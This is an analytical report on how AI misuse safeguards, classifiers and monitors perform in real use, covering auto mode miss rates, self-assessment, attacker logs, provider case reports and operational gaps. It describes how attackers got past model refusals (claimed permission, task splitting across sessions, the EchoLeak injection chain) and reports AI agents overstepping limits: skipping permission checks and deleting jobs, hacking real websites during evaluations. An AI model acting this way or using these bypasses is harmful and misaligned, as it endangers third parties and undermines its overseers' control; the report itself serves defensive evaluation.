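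The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also clears about 11% of the real overreaching actions that the first stage flagged, which raises the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

Anthropic does not say whether anyone checked that the 10,000 actions were harmless. As with refusal rates, this hardly affects the false positive rate if dangerous actions are rare. Some of the roughly 40 blocked actions may have been dangerous, in which case the true false positive rate is a little lower than 0.4%. But the roughly 9,960 allowed actions could also include dangerous ones, and the test would not reveal them.

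The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine misses. (The first stage's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) A standard way to find which true miss rates *p* are compatible with an observed rate *p̂* in *n* cases is to keep every *p* for which

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p̂* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, this gives a 95% interval from 9.4% to 29.7% for the share of overreaching actions that the classifier misses.

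For the synthetic actions, the same formula gives a much narrower interval, from 4.4% to 7.3%. But those examples all concern data leaks, while the real cases include deletions and other kinds of overreach. A larger synthetic set would narrow the interval further without making it more relevant to the real cases that aren't data leaks.

The 52 cases may also be unusually easy to catch. Each was included because a person noticed it, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which a classifier may well miss more often. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so that stage's 6.6% miss rate is probably too low. The company calls 17% "the honest number", and it is more informative than the synthetic 5.7%, but it still seems safer to treat it as a rough miss rate for noticed cases than as the miss rate of the product.

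Even a small set of real cases can reveal how a classifier fails. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Synthetic data leaks would probably not expose this weakness, because it depends on what real users say in passing.

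### Comparing auto mode with human approval

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the decision partly with an analysis of real sessions from May and June. The analysis covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

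This is one of the few published comparisons of harm in live use, but it is hard to interpret because its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions and 24 went seriously wrong in each. If the safety systems flagged those 24 plus 357 other sessions in manual mode and 976 others in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The difference would come entirely from the number of less serious sessions flagged. Users also choose their mode, and people who approve each action by hand may be doing riskier work. Reporting serious harm per thousand sessions in each mode would help with the first problem, and randomly assigning users to modes would help with the second.

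The labels also have weaknesses, because the comparison could not include harm that the safety systems never flagged, and a model, not a person, graded the cases that were included.

Anthropic used planted dangerous commands to obtain known labels. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers, who did not know what the study was measuring, refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Axelsson had predicted much the same of operators who see too many false alarms.

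The study also measured how two safety layers overlap, which is rare. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If human and classifier errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. People therefore added very little protection where the classifier failed, although they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Careful reviewers of important systems would probably do better, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

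In further tests, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Trajectory Labs, another outside company, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode. This is poor evidence about auto mode itself, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. The result for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is better evidence about a safeguard. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when its automatic review was on. The comparison is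 still a laboratory test commissioned by Anthropic, and it used a common browser connection without the protections in either company's own browser products.

Customers can also count the actions a safety system blocks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one company where about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce the same number. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session in which it judges 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. The customer would have to review a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were dangerous.

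### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) describes a method that searches live traffic for misuse of every kind. In each conversation, after Claude answers the user as usual, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then gives a preliminary judgement, stating whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is at stake and whether it refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and explains its assessment in one sentence.

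The method adds little to the computing bill because Claude has just processed the conversation and the intermediate results are still in memory. Claude only has to process the new instruction and write a few words. A separate model of the same size would have to read the whole conversation first, and doing that for all traffic could nearly double the bill. Self-assessment should also improve with each new Claude model, without anyone training a new classifier.

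On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The labels come from the stronger classifier, which is itself a language model with instructions for judging misuse, so the 78% measures agreement between two models. It would be recall on harmful conversations only if the stronger classifier flagged all of them and nothing else.

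Suppose that traffic contains 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier catches 600. If self-assessment flags 78% of those, it catches 468. It might also catch all of the other 400, or none. Its recall could therefore be anywhere from 46.8% to 86.8%. More generally, if the stronger classifier catches a share *c* of harmful conversations,

0.78*c* ≤ recall ≤ 0.78*c* + (1 − *c*).

If the same disguises work on both models, recall is near the lower end. Yang's experiments give some reason to expect this, because language models judging the same text often missed the same dangerous actions.

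The 1% false positive rate may be overstated. If Anthropic also used the stronger classifier to decide which conversations were harmless, any misuse that only self-assessment detected would count as a false alarm. Even if the 1% is correct, false alarms would outnumber rare attacks, so human reviewers would need the priority score to find them.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises a different objection, that a jailbreak that has just persuaded Claude to help may also persuade it that nothing is wrong. A separate classifier understands less of the conversation, but the attacker has not already persuaded it. O'Shei therefore expects companies to keep independent controls alongside self-assessment.

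The agreement figures are weak evidence against this objection. Conversations that fooled Claude but not the outside classifier would be among the 22% that self-assessment failed to flag, or the 6% of high-priority ones, so this kind of failure cannot have been common in the conversations Anthropic tested. But most people who misuse a model probably don't use an elaborate jailbreak, and self-assessment could agree with an outside classifier on ordinary misuse while failing against the few attackers who do. Anthropic made the opposite choice in auto mode, where it hides the agent's explanations from the classifier to keep the classifier independent of the agent.

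The most important result Zhang and colleagues report is that, since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is direct evidence that those methods were missing real misuse in production, evidence that neither a refusal rate nor a red-team test could have provided. Their miss rate is still unknown, because nobody knows how much misuse remains undetected. Anthropic has also used the findings to improve its other classifiers, which should reduce future misses.

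Outsiders have little chance of checking such results. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* notes that its researchers had no access to the monitoring systems of leading AI companies.

### A change of view on offline monitoring

The October results contrast with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company said it had deprioritised offline monitoring because the results were not actionable enough. By the summer, Anthropic listed offline monitoring among the additional layers around Fable 5, and in October it credited self-assessment with finding misuse that everything else had missed.

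The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The February decision concerned biological weapons, where real attacks may be so rare that almost every flag is a false alarm. Self-assessment covers all kinds of misuse, and a large-scale operation leaves many conversations for reviewers to connect. Self-assessment also gives reviewers a ranking and a reason for each flag, which are easier to act on than a bare score. Anthropic had also kept some offline monitoring in February, since the same Anthropic report describes automatic monitoring of Claude Code use inside the company.

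With the February decision, however, Anthropic reduced its effort on one of the few methods that could find misses in live traffic, and it did so for biological weapons, where a single miss could matter most. Even if a monitor rarely leads to action against an account, people can read a sample of its flags to learn what the real-time classifiers let through.

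## Attackers' logs and providers' case reports

Anthropic's self-assessment results show that real attackers get past its other safeguards, but the company has not published the conversations involved. Outsiders can still learn something about such attacks from logs attackers leave behind and from cases providers choose to describe.

### Logs from attackers' machines

Coding agents such as Claude Code save a history of prompts on the user's computer. Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, collected such histories from attackers and published an analysis of them in August 2026. Talos's Nick Biasini said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake. The files came from machines running Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cursor, a code editor that works with several companies' models.

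The attackers used these tools to write malicious software, run frauds and hunt for vulnerabilities. Talos concluded that the models' guardrails gave little protection, whichever model or platform the attackers chose. Most attackers claimed permission, for instance by saying they owned the target or were taking part in a security exercise, and the model often accepted this without proof. One saved the claim in the model's long-term memory, so it applied to every later session. Talos found no ciphers or other sophisticated disguises. Google has also seen attackers pose as students and researchers.

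In one of Talos's cases, the safeguard acted too late. An attacker who understood little about programming asked for a tool to flood a server with traffic, supposedly to test a home network's defences. The model built the tool after the attacker answered its questions about the target. The attacker later came back with technical problems, which revealed that the traffic would come from Android televisions and that the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model then objected repeatedly, but the attacker already had the basic software.

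A test that graded only the last few replies would count this as a successful defence. The late refusals had some value, because the attacker could not maintain the tool alone and had to keep getting the model to help. But they could not undo the earlier help, so an evaluator should record what the attacker had already obtained when the first layer intervened.

In another case, the operator of a bulk email system wanted to contact tens of millions of people, with subject lines implying that they had accounts on the operator's site. The model immediately flagged the plan as "phishing-adjacent", but dropped its objection when the operator said that the recipients were former users. It also made up an innocent explanation for the names of unrelated companies in the data. A classifier given only the later exchanges would probably have found nothing but routine work on an email system.

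Attackers could not get past some refusals. One model would not look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram, so the attacker switched to a model without safeguards. That attacker's AI agent later copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users. In another operator's 64 sessions, refusals were inconsistent. The model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and it declined to build a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, a short claim of ownership was enough to get help with similar attacks.

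Talos gives examples and broad judgements but doesn't report what share of requests the models refused. Some of the people in its collection seem to have been honest. One had set up a workspace listing the systems that a private bug bounty allowed them to test, and produced more than 40 findings with the model's help. Refusing that work would have been a false positive. Biasini acknowledged that models are "in a tough spot" because security professionals need the same help as attackers.

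The logs are also incomplete. Talos recovered one credential thief's instructions and results but no conversations, so the recovered files don't show whether the model ever refused. Even a complete log from an attacker's machine would lack the provider's classifier scores and offline monitoring findings. So Talos can show that a harmful answer got through, but often not which layers missed it or whether the provider later banned the account.

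### Misuse that Anthropic disrupted

Providers can see much of what Talos could not. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means covertly using Claude's answers to train a competing model.

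The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos-class models, which have stronger safeguards. Two cases suggest that those safeguards affect which models attackers use. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic attributes to the classifiers on its stronger models. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees considered weaker.

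But Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months, and the report leaves out any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect. Both groups also continued their work elsewhere, although an evaluation of Fable alone would count both cases as successes for the safeguards. The bird flu researcher did lose some help by moving, since Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help.

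For several operations, Anthropic describes how Claude and the safeguards around it responded.

| Operation | Response | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Guided-weapons developers in Yemen | Blocked many requests, but not all | Split the work across sessions and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Iranian malware developer | Refused nine in ten openly malicious requests | Broke the work into smaller tasks, which Claude refused less consistently |
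| Surveillance of Chinese citizens | Refused to produce a report on unrest | Asked again and got guidance naming ten people as targets |
| Iranian security units | Refused explicit profiling, but not many requests for surveillance software | Built and released a browser extension that harvested identities |
| Network of deceptive dating apps | Complied in effectively all sampled exchanges | Used AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people |

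Claude did best when the attackers stated their purpose openly, which fits Talos's finding that a simple pretext often worked. The nine-in-ten refusal rate is limited evidence because it comes from a single attacker and covers only openly malicious requests, which are the easiest to recognise.

The report also shows how Anthropic found the nine influence operations it covers. Seven came to light through internal detection or investigations. The other two began with tips, one from the research project All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI, so Anthropic's own monitoring had probably missed them. But these cases don't show how often Anthropic misses operations, because outsiders can report only the ones they notice.

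One of the biological cases began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project involved making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. A count of blocked prompts would therefore understate the classifier's value, because the block also led investigators to the platform.

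Banning the accounts had less effect. The platform's operator regained access within days and later changed the software so that other companies' models handled the requests Claude would refuse. A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen access keys, so the activity looked like that of the keys' legitimate owners.

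In a case from Mali, the attacker used Claude to design a national surveillance platform that ran on local computers with other models. A ban ended Claude's help with the design but could not affect the finished software. Evaluators who credit bans with slowing attackers should therefore estimate how quickly attackers return and what they can already do without the model.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

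Anthropic's best-known case is a campaign that it detected in September 2025, described publicly that November, and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps.

The attackers posed as employees of a security company and divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic eventually noticed the activity, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. Because offline detection flagged the campaign, it would not count as a miss by the whole system, even though some of the break-ins had already succeeded. A miss rate for espionage would therefore need a time limit. It could, for example, measure the share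 of campaigns not flagged before the first theft of data.

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Some used publicly available software that automates most stages of an attack.

### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI publishes similar case studies. The latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared on October 8, 2026 and covers a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian group set up a fake research centre in Latin America, and that the centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for.

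Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI mostly saw the Russian operators using its models to write internal reports to a superior, rather than campaign material. A classifier trained to recognise propaganda could easily miss a user whose requests look like office paperwork. Investigators can do better by following connections between accounts and outside websites. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an inquiry that began with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much larger operation built around a self-described expert community based in Israel.

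Google's most recent report is the November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. Mancini (2026) reports in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* that attackers now use autonomous systems that monitor software updates, work out which flaw each update repairs, and build an attack on that flaw without human involvement.

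Google can also draw on Mandiant, its incident response business, for evidence that a company selling only AI models would lack. Its May 2026 edition uses Mandiant's work as well as Gemini and the company's own research. Mandiant's clients typically call after a break-in, so investigators can start from the damage and work back to the AI tools involved. This can uncover attacks that the model's provider never noticed.

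For example, a CyberInsider article on the September edition describes an attacker who used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in under six hours. Offline monitoring the next day would have been too late to prevent the thefts. Incident responders see only attacks that did enough damage for someone to notice. They may also be unable to find out which model the attacker used or what its safeguards did.

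### Public chats and jailbreak prompts

Researchers had collected real conversations and jailbreaks before such reports became common. From 2023, the WildChat project offered people free use of OpenAI's models if they agreed to have their conversations published, and it released about a million of them. TrustAIRLab, a research group in Germany, collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord and other public sources between December 2022 and December 2023, and classified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Five of these worked about 95% of the time in laboratory tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

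WildChat contains questions from many ordinary users, so Anthropic could use it to set the thresholds of its classifiers. TrustAIRLab's prompts show how people shared jailbreaks when chatbots were new. But a person planning a serious crime is unlikely to agree to have their conversations published, and a prompt posted on a forum may never have worked against a product.

Neither collection records how a full set of safeguards responded. WildChat shows how the models replied, but not whether a provider's monitoring flagged the conversation or led to action. Its users also reached the models through the researchers' service, so OpenAI could not judge and ban them as it would its own account holders. A provider could replay the old prompts through a current system, but this would be another laboratory test with a fixed list of attacks.

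### Why these records give no miss rate

Talos and the providers each see only a part of all real attacks, and neither part is representative.

Talos is more likely to find attackers who got what they wanted. Someone who gives up after three refusals leaves little behind, while someone who builds a working operation may have a server full of files to expose. Let *m* be the share of attackers whom the safeguards fail to stop. If researchers recover logs from a share *a* of those attackers and from a share *b* of the ones who were stopped, the share of recovered logs in which the safeguards failed is

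*ma* / (*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*).

Suppose the safeguards stop 80% of attackers, so *m* is 20%. If Talos finds logs from 5% of the attackers who got through but only 0.1% of those who did not, the safeguards will appear to have failed in 93% of its logs. The result would be the same if the safeguards really failed against 93% of attackers and Talos were equally likely to find logs from either group. Talos can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't know *a* or *b*. Its collection also favours careless attackers and those who use coding tools, since a chat in a web browser doesn't leave the same files.

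Providers' reports have the opposite bias. They describe only attackers the provider caught, so every case ends in detection, whether the provider catches 90% of attackers or 1%. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. If next year's report contained twice as many cases, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

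Some cases are also hard to label. Two of Anthropic's biological cases involved toxin research that could lead to medicines or weapons. The classifier let most of it through by design, because it targets known weapons of catastrophic potential. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Counting these cases as misses would fault the classifier for allowing work it was not built to stop, but excluding them would hide a limit of the system.

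A provider could still use Talos's logs to measure its own recall by matching them to accounts and checking how many it had already flagged. If it had flagged 30 of 40 accounts, its recall for this group would be 75%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 86%. Its recall for attackers in general would probably be lower, because people who leave their logs exposed are likely to make other mistakes that give them away. Comparing two providers' cases could also support a capture–recapture estimate, provided neither had learned of its cases from the other, as Anthropic did when OpenAI told it about one.

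### Attacks that benchmarks neglect

One well-documented case is enough to show that an attack exists, so selection effects matter less for that question. Reports from sources with opposite biases are an even stronger reason to take an attack seriously.

Both Talos and Anthropic describe attackers who split harmful work across sessions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* focuses on this method in its account of the Talos study. The clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that divided break-ins among more than a dozen specialised agents without giving any of them the overall goal. Talos found that its operators had compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, with little or no resistance from the models.

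A simple calculation shows why this works. Imagine a classifier that would flag the complete request 90% of the time, but flags each of its 20 harmless-looking parts only 2% of the time. If the decisions are independent, the chance that it flags at least one part is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

Even then, the provider gets only a weak signal about one small task. A benchmark that sends the complete request would show 90% recall but not reveal this problem. A better test would give the attacker a project to finish over several days and let the defenders combine evidence from every session.

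In other cases, the harm is not visible in the conversation. The dating app network in Anthropic's report ran more than 4,700 AI personas over two weeks in April 2026. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. The conversations were fraudulent because the apps presented the personas as real people and charged users to talk to them. A grader would need to know this to recognise the harm.

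An operation can also use models from several companies. The dating apps used Claude for conversation, a second model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and a third to make pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly observes that attackers may use different models at different stages. Each provider therefore sees only part of such an operation, even if it tests its own safeguards thoroughly.

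One account also sometimes carries the requests of many people. Google found underground services that claim to run their own models but rely on jailbroken commercial ones. One of Anthropic's biological cases came from a reseller that sent tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. Offline monitoring that judges an account by its history would mix these people together, and a ban would affect all of them.

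Attackers can test their techniques before using them at scale. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Attackers in Microsoft's email contest also succeeded even though most attempts were stopped.

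## Safeguard failures discovered in operation

Most of the attackers in those logs and case reports had to persuade a model or slip past a classifier. But some traffic never meets the classifier at all. If a classifier misses a share *m* of the attacks it examines, and a share *u* of attacks arrive by a route where it isn't running, the share it fails to stop is

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*.

If a classifier misses 1% of the attacks it checks (*m*) and 5% of all attacks take a route it doesn't guard (*u*), about 6% of attacks get past it. Halving *m* lowers this only to about 5.5%, so a more accurate classifier hardly helps. Red-teamers who attack the classifier can measure *m* but not *u*. Attackers who discover the unguarded route will also prefer it, which raises *u*.

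### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic disclosed the best-documented case in its second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026. Its contractors converse with its models and rate the answers on separate human-feedback platforms. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers blocked nothing on those platforms until April 2026. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

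The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the traffic, that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off blocking and stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have identified as harmful. Reviewers therefore received nothing from these platforms, just as they would have if nobody had asked a harmful question.

Anthropic also exempts some users on purpose. Its February 2026 report lists a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, a product for US government users with security clearances, and a few hundred other people. Anthropic vets such cases by hand. The accidental exemption covered about five times as many people as the life sciences company's exemption, and outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic now says that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. It concedes that someone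 planning an attack could probably have got a job at a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

The February report contains a standard for judging such a gap. If the output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions as a result, Anthropic would consider this similar to a period when a universal jailbreak was available, "although worse". It expected such events to be rare and highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most 10–20% of days. On the feedback platforms, the gap was open every day for eleven months, nine of which had already passed when Anthropic published the standard. This comparison overstates the danger, since only contractors could use the route and few of them may have known that it was open.

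### Replaying the contractors' conversations

Anthropic had no flags to consult, so it had to run the old traffic through a newer model, which was possible only because it had kept the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 examined every human turn from the affected period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content, and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number |
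|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use (useful for legitimate or harmful purposes). Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

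That is probably right, because few people want to build such weapons and nobody seems to have publicized the route. Still, the review's finding of 62 suspicious transcripts, none of them alarming, is weaker evidence than it sounds.

The red-teaming transcripts are the most obvious weak point. An attacker who had taken a red-teaming job, the route Anthropic describes, would appear among these 378 transcripts and not among the 62. Finding no misuse in a random sample of 30 is compatible with misuse in up to about 35 of the 378. Reading more transcripts might not reveal it, since a red-teamer with bad intentions would ask much the same questions as an honest one.

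The review's recall is also unknown. Anthropic's cascade flagged 0.05% of production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags, compared with the review's 1,197 transcripts. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one transcript can contain many exchanges, the contractors may seldom have discussed biology, and most of the 66,500 flags would have been false alarms. But the difference is large enough that the transcripts probably don't match what the classifiers would have blocked.

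Anthropic could estimate the review's recall from the red-teaming exercises, which resemble planted attacks. The review caught 378 red-teaming conversations about biology, which is about 95% of them if work assignments show that contractors carried out 400, but only 19% if they carried out 2,000. Even a high figure would apply mainly to the open requests that red-teamers make. Sonnet 5 was checking human turns, and a disguised request can look innocent until the model starts to answer it, which is why the exchange classifier exists.

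Anthropic is confident partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document, explains Anthropic's reasoning that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But the 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each, which is far more than the dozens of queries Anthropic thinks a non-expert would need. Someone could have collected that help in many short conversations. Grouping the transcripts by person and looking for a sustained interest in dangerous biology would test for this better than measuring the length of conversations.

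The blogger thezvi also questions the premise. A would-be attacker may be stuck at only one or two points, and a single good answer could be enough to get past those points. Anthropic has acknowledged some uncertainty about this.

### How the risk rating changed

In February Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it revised that earlier rating to low. The August report also raised the company's rating for misaligned models from very low to low, but for unrelated reasons. The company has no strict definition of either label, as thezvi points out in discussing the misalignment rating, so nobody can convert the correction into a probability.

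Anthropic says that in its February assessment it had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a place where misuse could occur. It made the correction for this reason, not because of new evidence about the classifiers' accuracy. In that assessment, Anthropic did discuss attackers who exploit an exemption, but called this unlikely because of its vetting, which was a reasonable argument for the exemptions it knew about.

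Anthropic learned of a related incident on the same platforms in April 2026, through an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The route had already been open for several weeks, so an evaluation that measured only response time would miss most of the exposure.

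Anthropic now considers it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere, and it had already found one by the time it published the report. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. If someone claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers, thezvi would see a good chance that the person had gone around them without a jailbreak.

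### Checks for missing layers

Anthropic already had a routine check for layers that work on one platform but not another. According to its February report, the company regularly sends batches of identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own systems, and verifies that the classifiers block the same content on each. This test is sensible because the same model can reach customers through different software, and an update may fail on only one platform.

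The check would probably not have caught the feedback gap. The fault was in a flag on the contractors' traffic, so all three platforms could have blocked an unflagged test prompt while letting the contractors' prompts through. Anthropic was running the check by February 2026, but the gap lasted until April. Either the check did not include the feedback platforms or it failed there, and the first seems much more likely because Anthropic had not thought of them as a risk surface. The company's periodic inventory of deployed models has the same limitation, since it can reveal a missing safeguard only on the surfaces it lists.

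Sending a test prompt from an ordinary contractor's account would have exposed the problem at once, as would comparing each platform's flag count with the number expected. At the production rate of 0.05%, the feedback platforms should have produced about 200 flags a day. Even if the true rate was a hundred times lower, the chance of a week without any flags would have been about one in a million.

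A provider can also start from the traffic instead of a list of products, by comparing the number of requests its models answered with the number its classifiers scored:

unexplained requests = requests answered − requests scored − requests with an authorised exemption.

This count doesn't require anyone to know which requests were attacks, so it avoids the base-rate problem. Coverage may be the only part of a layered system's performance that a provider can measure almost exactly on live traffic. The weakest term in the count is the last one, authorised exemptions. If the provider had counted the internal-use flag as an authorised exemption, the contractors' traffic, about 400,000 exchanges a day, would not have shown up as unexplained. The provider therefore also needs to check who is using each exemption, which should reveal 50,000 outside contractors under a label for internal use.

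### Gaps in internal monitoring

Anthropic has found similar gaps in the monitoring of its own employees' use of Claude, which looks mainly for harmful actions by the model rather than misuse by customers. Some of this monitoring checks only a sample, covering 25% of potentially consequential actions from the most common coding tools but only 0.2% of other internal programming traffic that shows signs of tool use. If the system samples each action independently, an agent in that other traffic would have to take about 350 harmful actions before the monitor had an even chance of examining one. The monitors can also miss harmful actions they examine. According to thezvi, a second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the true positives.

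One incident happened entirely outside this system. Anthropic was not logging one employee's use of Claude when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. People discovered the agents only after noticing the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. As on the feedback platforms, the missing safeguard also meant that Anthropic lacked the evidence to judge how much its absence mattered.

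A staff member of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking parts of this monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic admits that the monitoring does not cover all use of agents and can be disabled in simple ways. The commentary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company describes these weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Readers of the public version therefore can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

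### Failures at other companies

A layered system can also fail even when every layer is running. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot might later follow them and leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had a classifier to detect prompt injection, a filter to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule limiting which sites a page could load images from. The researchers found a way past each of these defenses and combined the bypasses into a single attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

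This problem could have existed even if every layer checked every request, so counting the checked requests would not have revealed it. To find it, someone had to attack the whole product and keep going after getting past the first layer.

In OpenAI's best-known failure of 2026, its AI agents autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, with no malicious user involved. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) recounts that OpenAI investigated, announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring, and later gave outside researchers access to information about the incident. The incident is evidence about how a company supervises agents, not about how well ChatGPT's safeguards stop attackers.

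According to thezvi, events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its old transcripts, and it found about 141,000 cases in which a model under evaluation had unintended internet access. In three incidents, models had hacked real websites, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed at the time.

That search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. They showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was responsible for a fourth incident in January 2026. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found all four known incidents and no others.

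Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the search, much like catching planted attacks, but four is a small sample. A search with recall *r* finds all four with probability *r*⁴, which is still 5% when *r* is 47%, so the search could have passed while missing half of all incidents. The test was also easy, because Anthropic knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

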